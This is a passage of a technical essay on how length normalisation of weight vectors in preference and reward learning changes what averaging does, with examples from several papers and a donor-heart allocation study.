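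Papers that restrict the length of the weight vectors give little justification for the comparison this creates between utility functions. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) caps the Euclidean length at 1 "for uniqueness". *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025) starts with credence spread evenly over all vectors of length at most 1 and cites earlier work for the choice. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) sets every candidate vector's length to 1 and averages the vectors, weighted by credence, to measure how closely a learner's beliefs match the true weights.

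Uniqueness is a good reason to use a rule when the aim is to describe one person's preferences, because it stops the same preferences from being written with many different numbers. But all three rules in the table provide it, so it can't be a reason to favor one of them over the others in a mixture. When the length can vary below 1, it may carry some information, since longer vectors mean more consistent choices in models of noisy choice, but consistency is not the same as importance.

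Averaging candidate reward functions doesn't always work well in practice. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019) inferred reward functions for five Atari games from ranked demonstrations. In four of the five games, agents trained on the single most probable reward function did better than agents trained on the average of the candidates. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the units from other effects of averaging.

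The same choice of length arises when researchers average people's preferences. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked 26 people to compare possible results of a system for allocating donor hearts. Their answers, to about 40 questions each on average, gave weights for six outcomes, such as years of life gained and the distance a heart travels. Zilberstein and colleagues call the sum-to-1 and Euclidean rules equivalent, which is true for any one person but not for an average.

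The weights in the reported average add up to 1, including 0.37 for years of life gained, 0.28 for survival on the waiting list and 0.04 for distance. Switching from the sum-to-1 rule to the Euclidean rule would make someone who cares equally about all six outcomes count about 2.4 times as much relative to someone who cares about only one. Neither rule is better justified as a way to treat the 26 people equally.

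Zilberstein and colleagues then used the averaged weights to design an allocation policy. In a simulation based on real transplant records, the policy achieved 95% of the best possible score, compared with 66% for the current US policy. The same weights define that score, so the result shows that the policy serves them well but doesn't test whether they combine people's preferences correctly.
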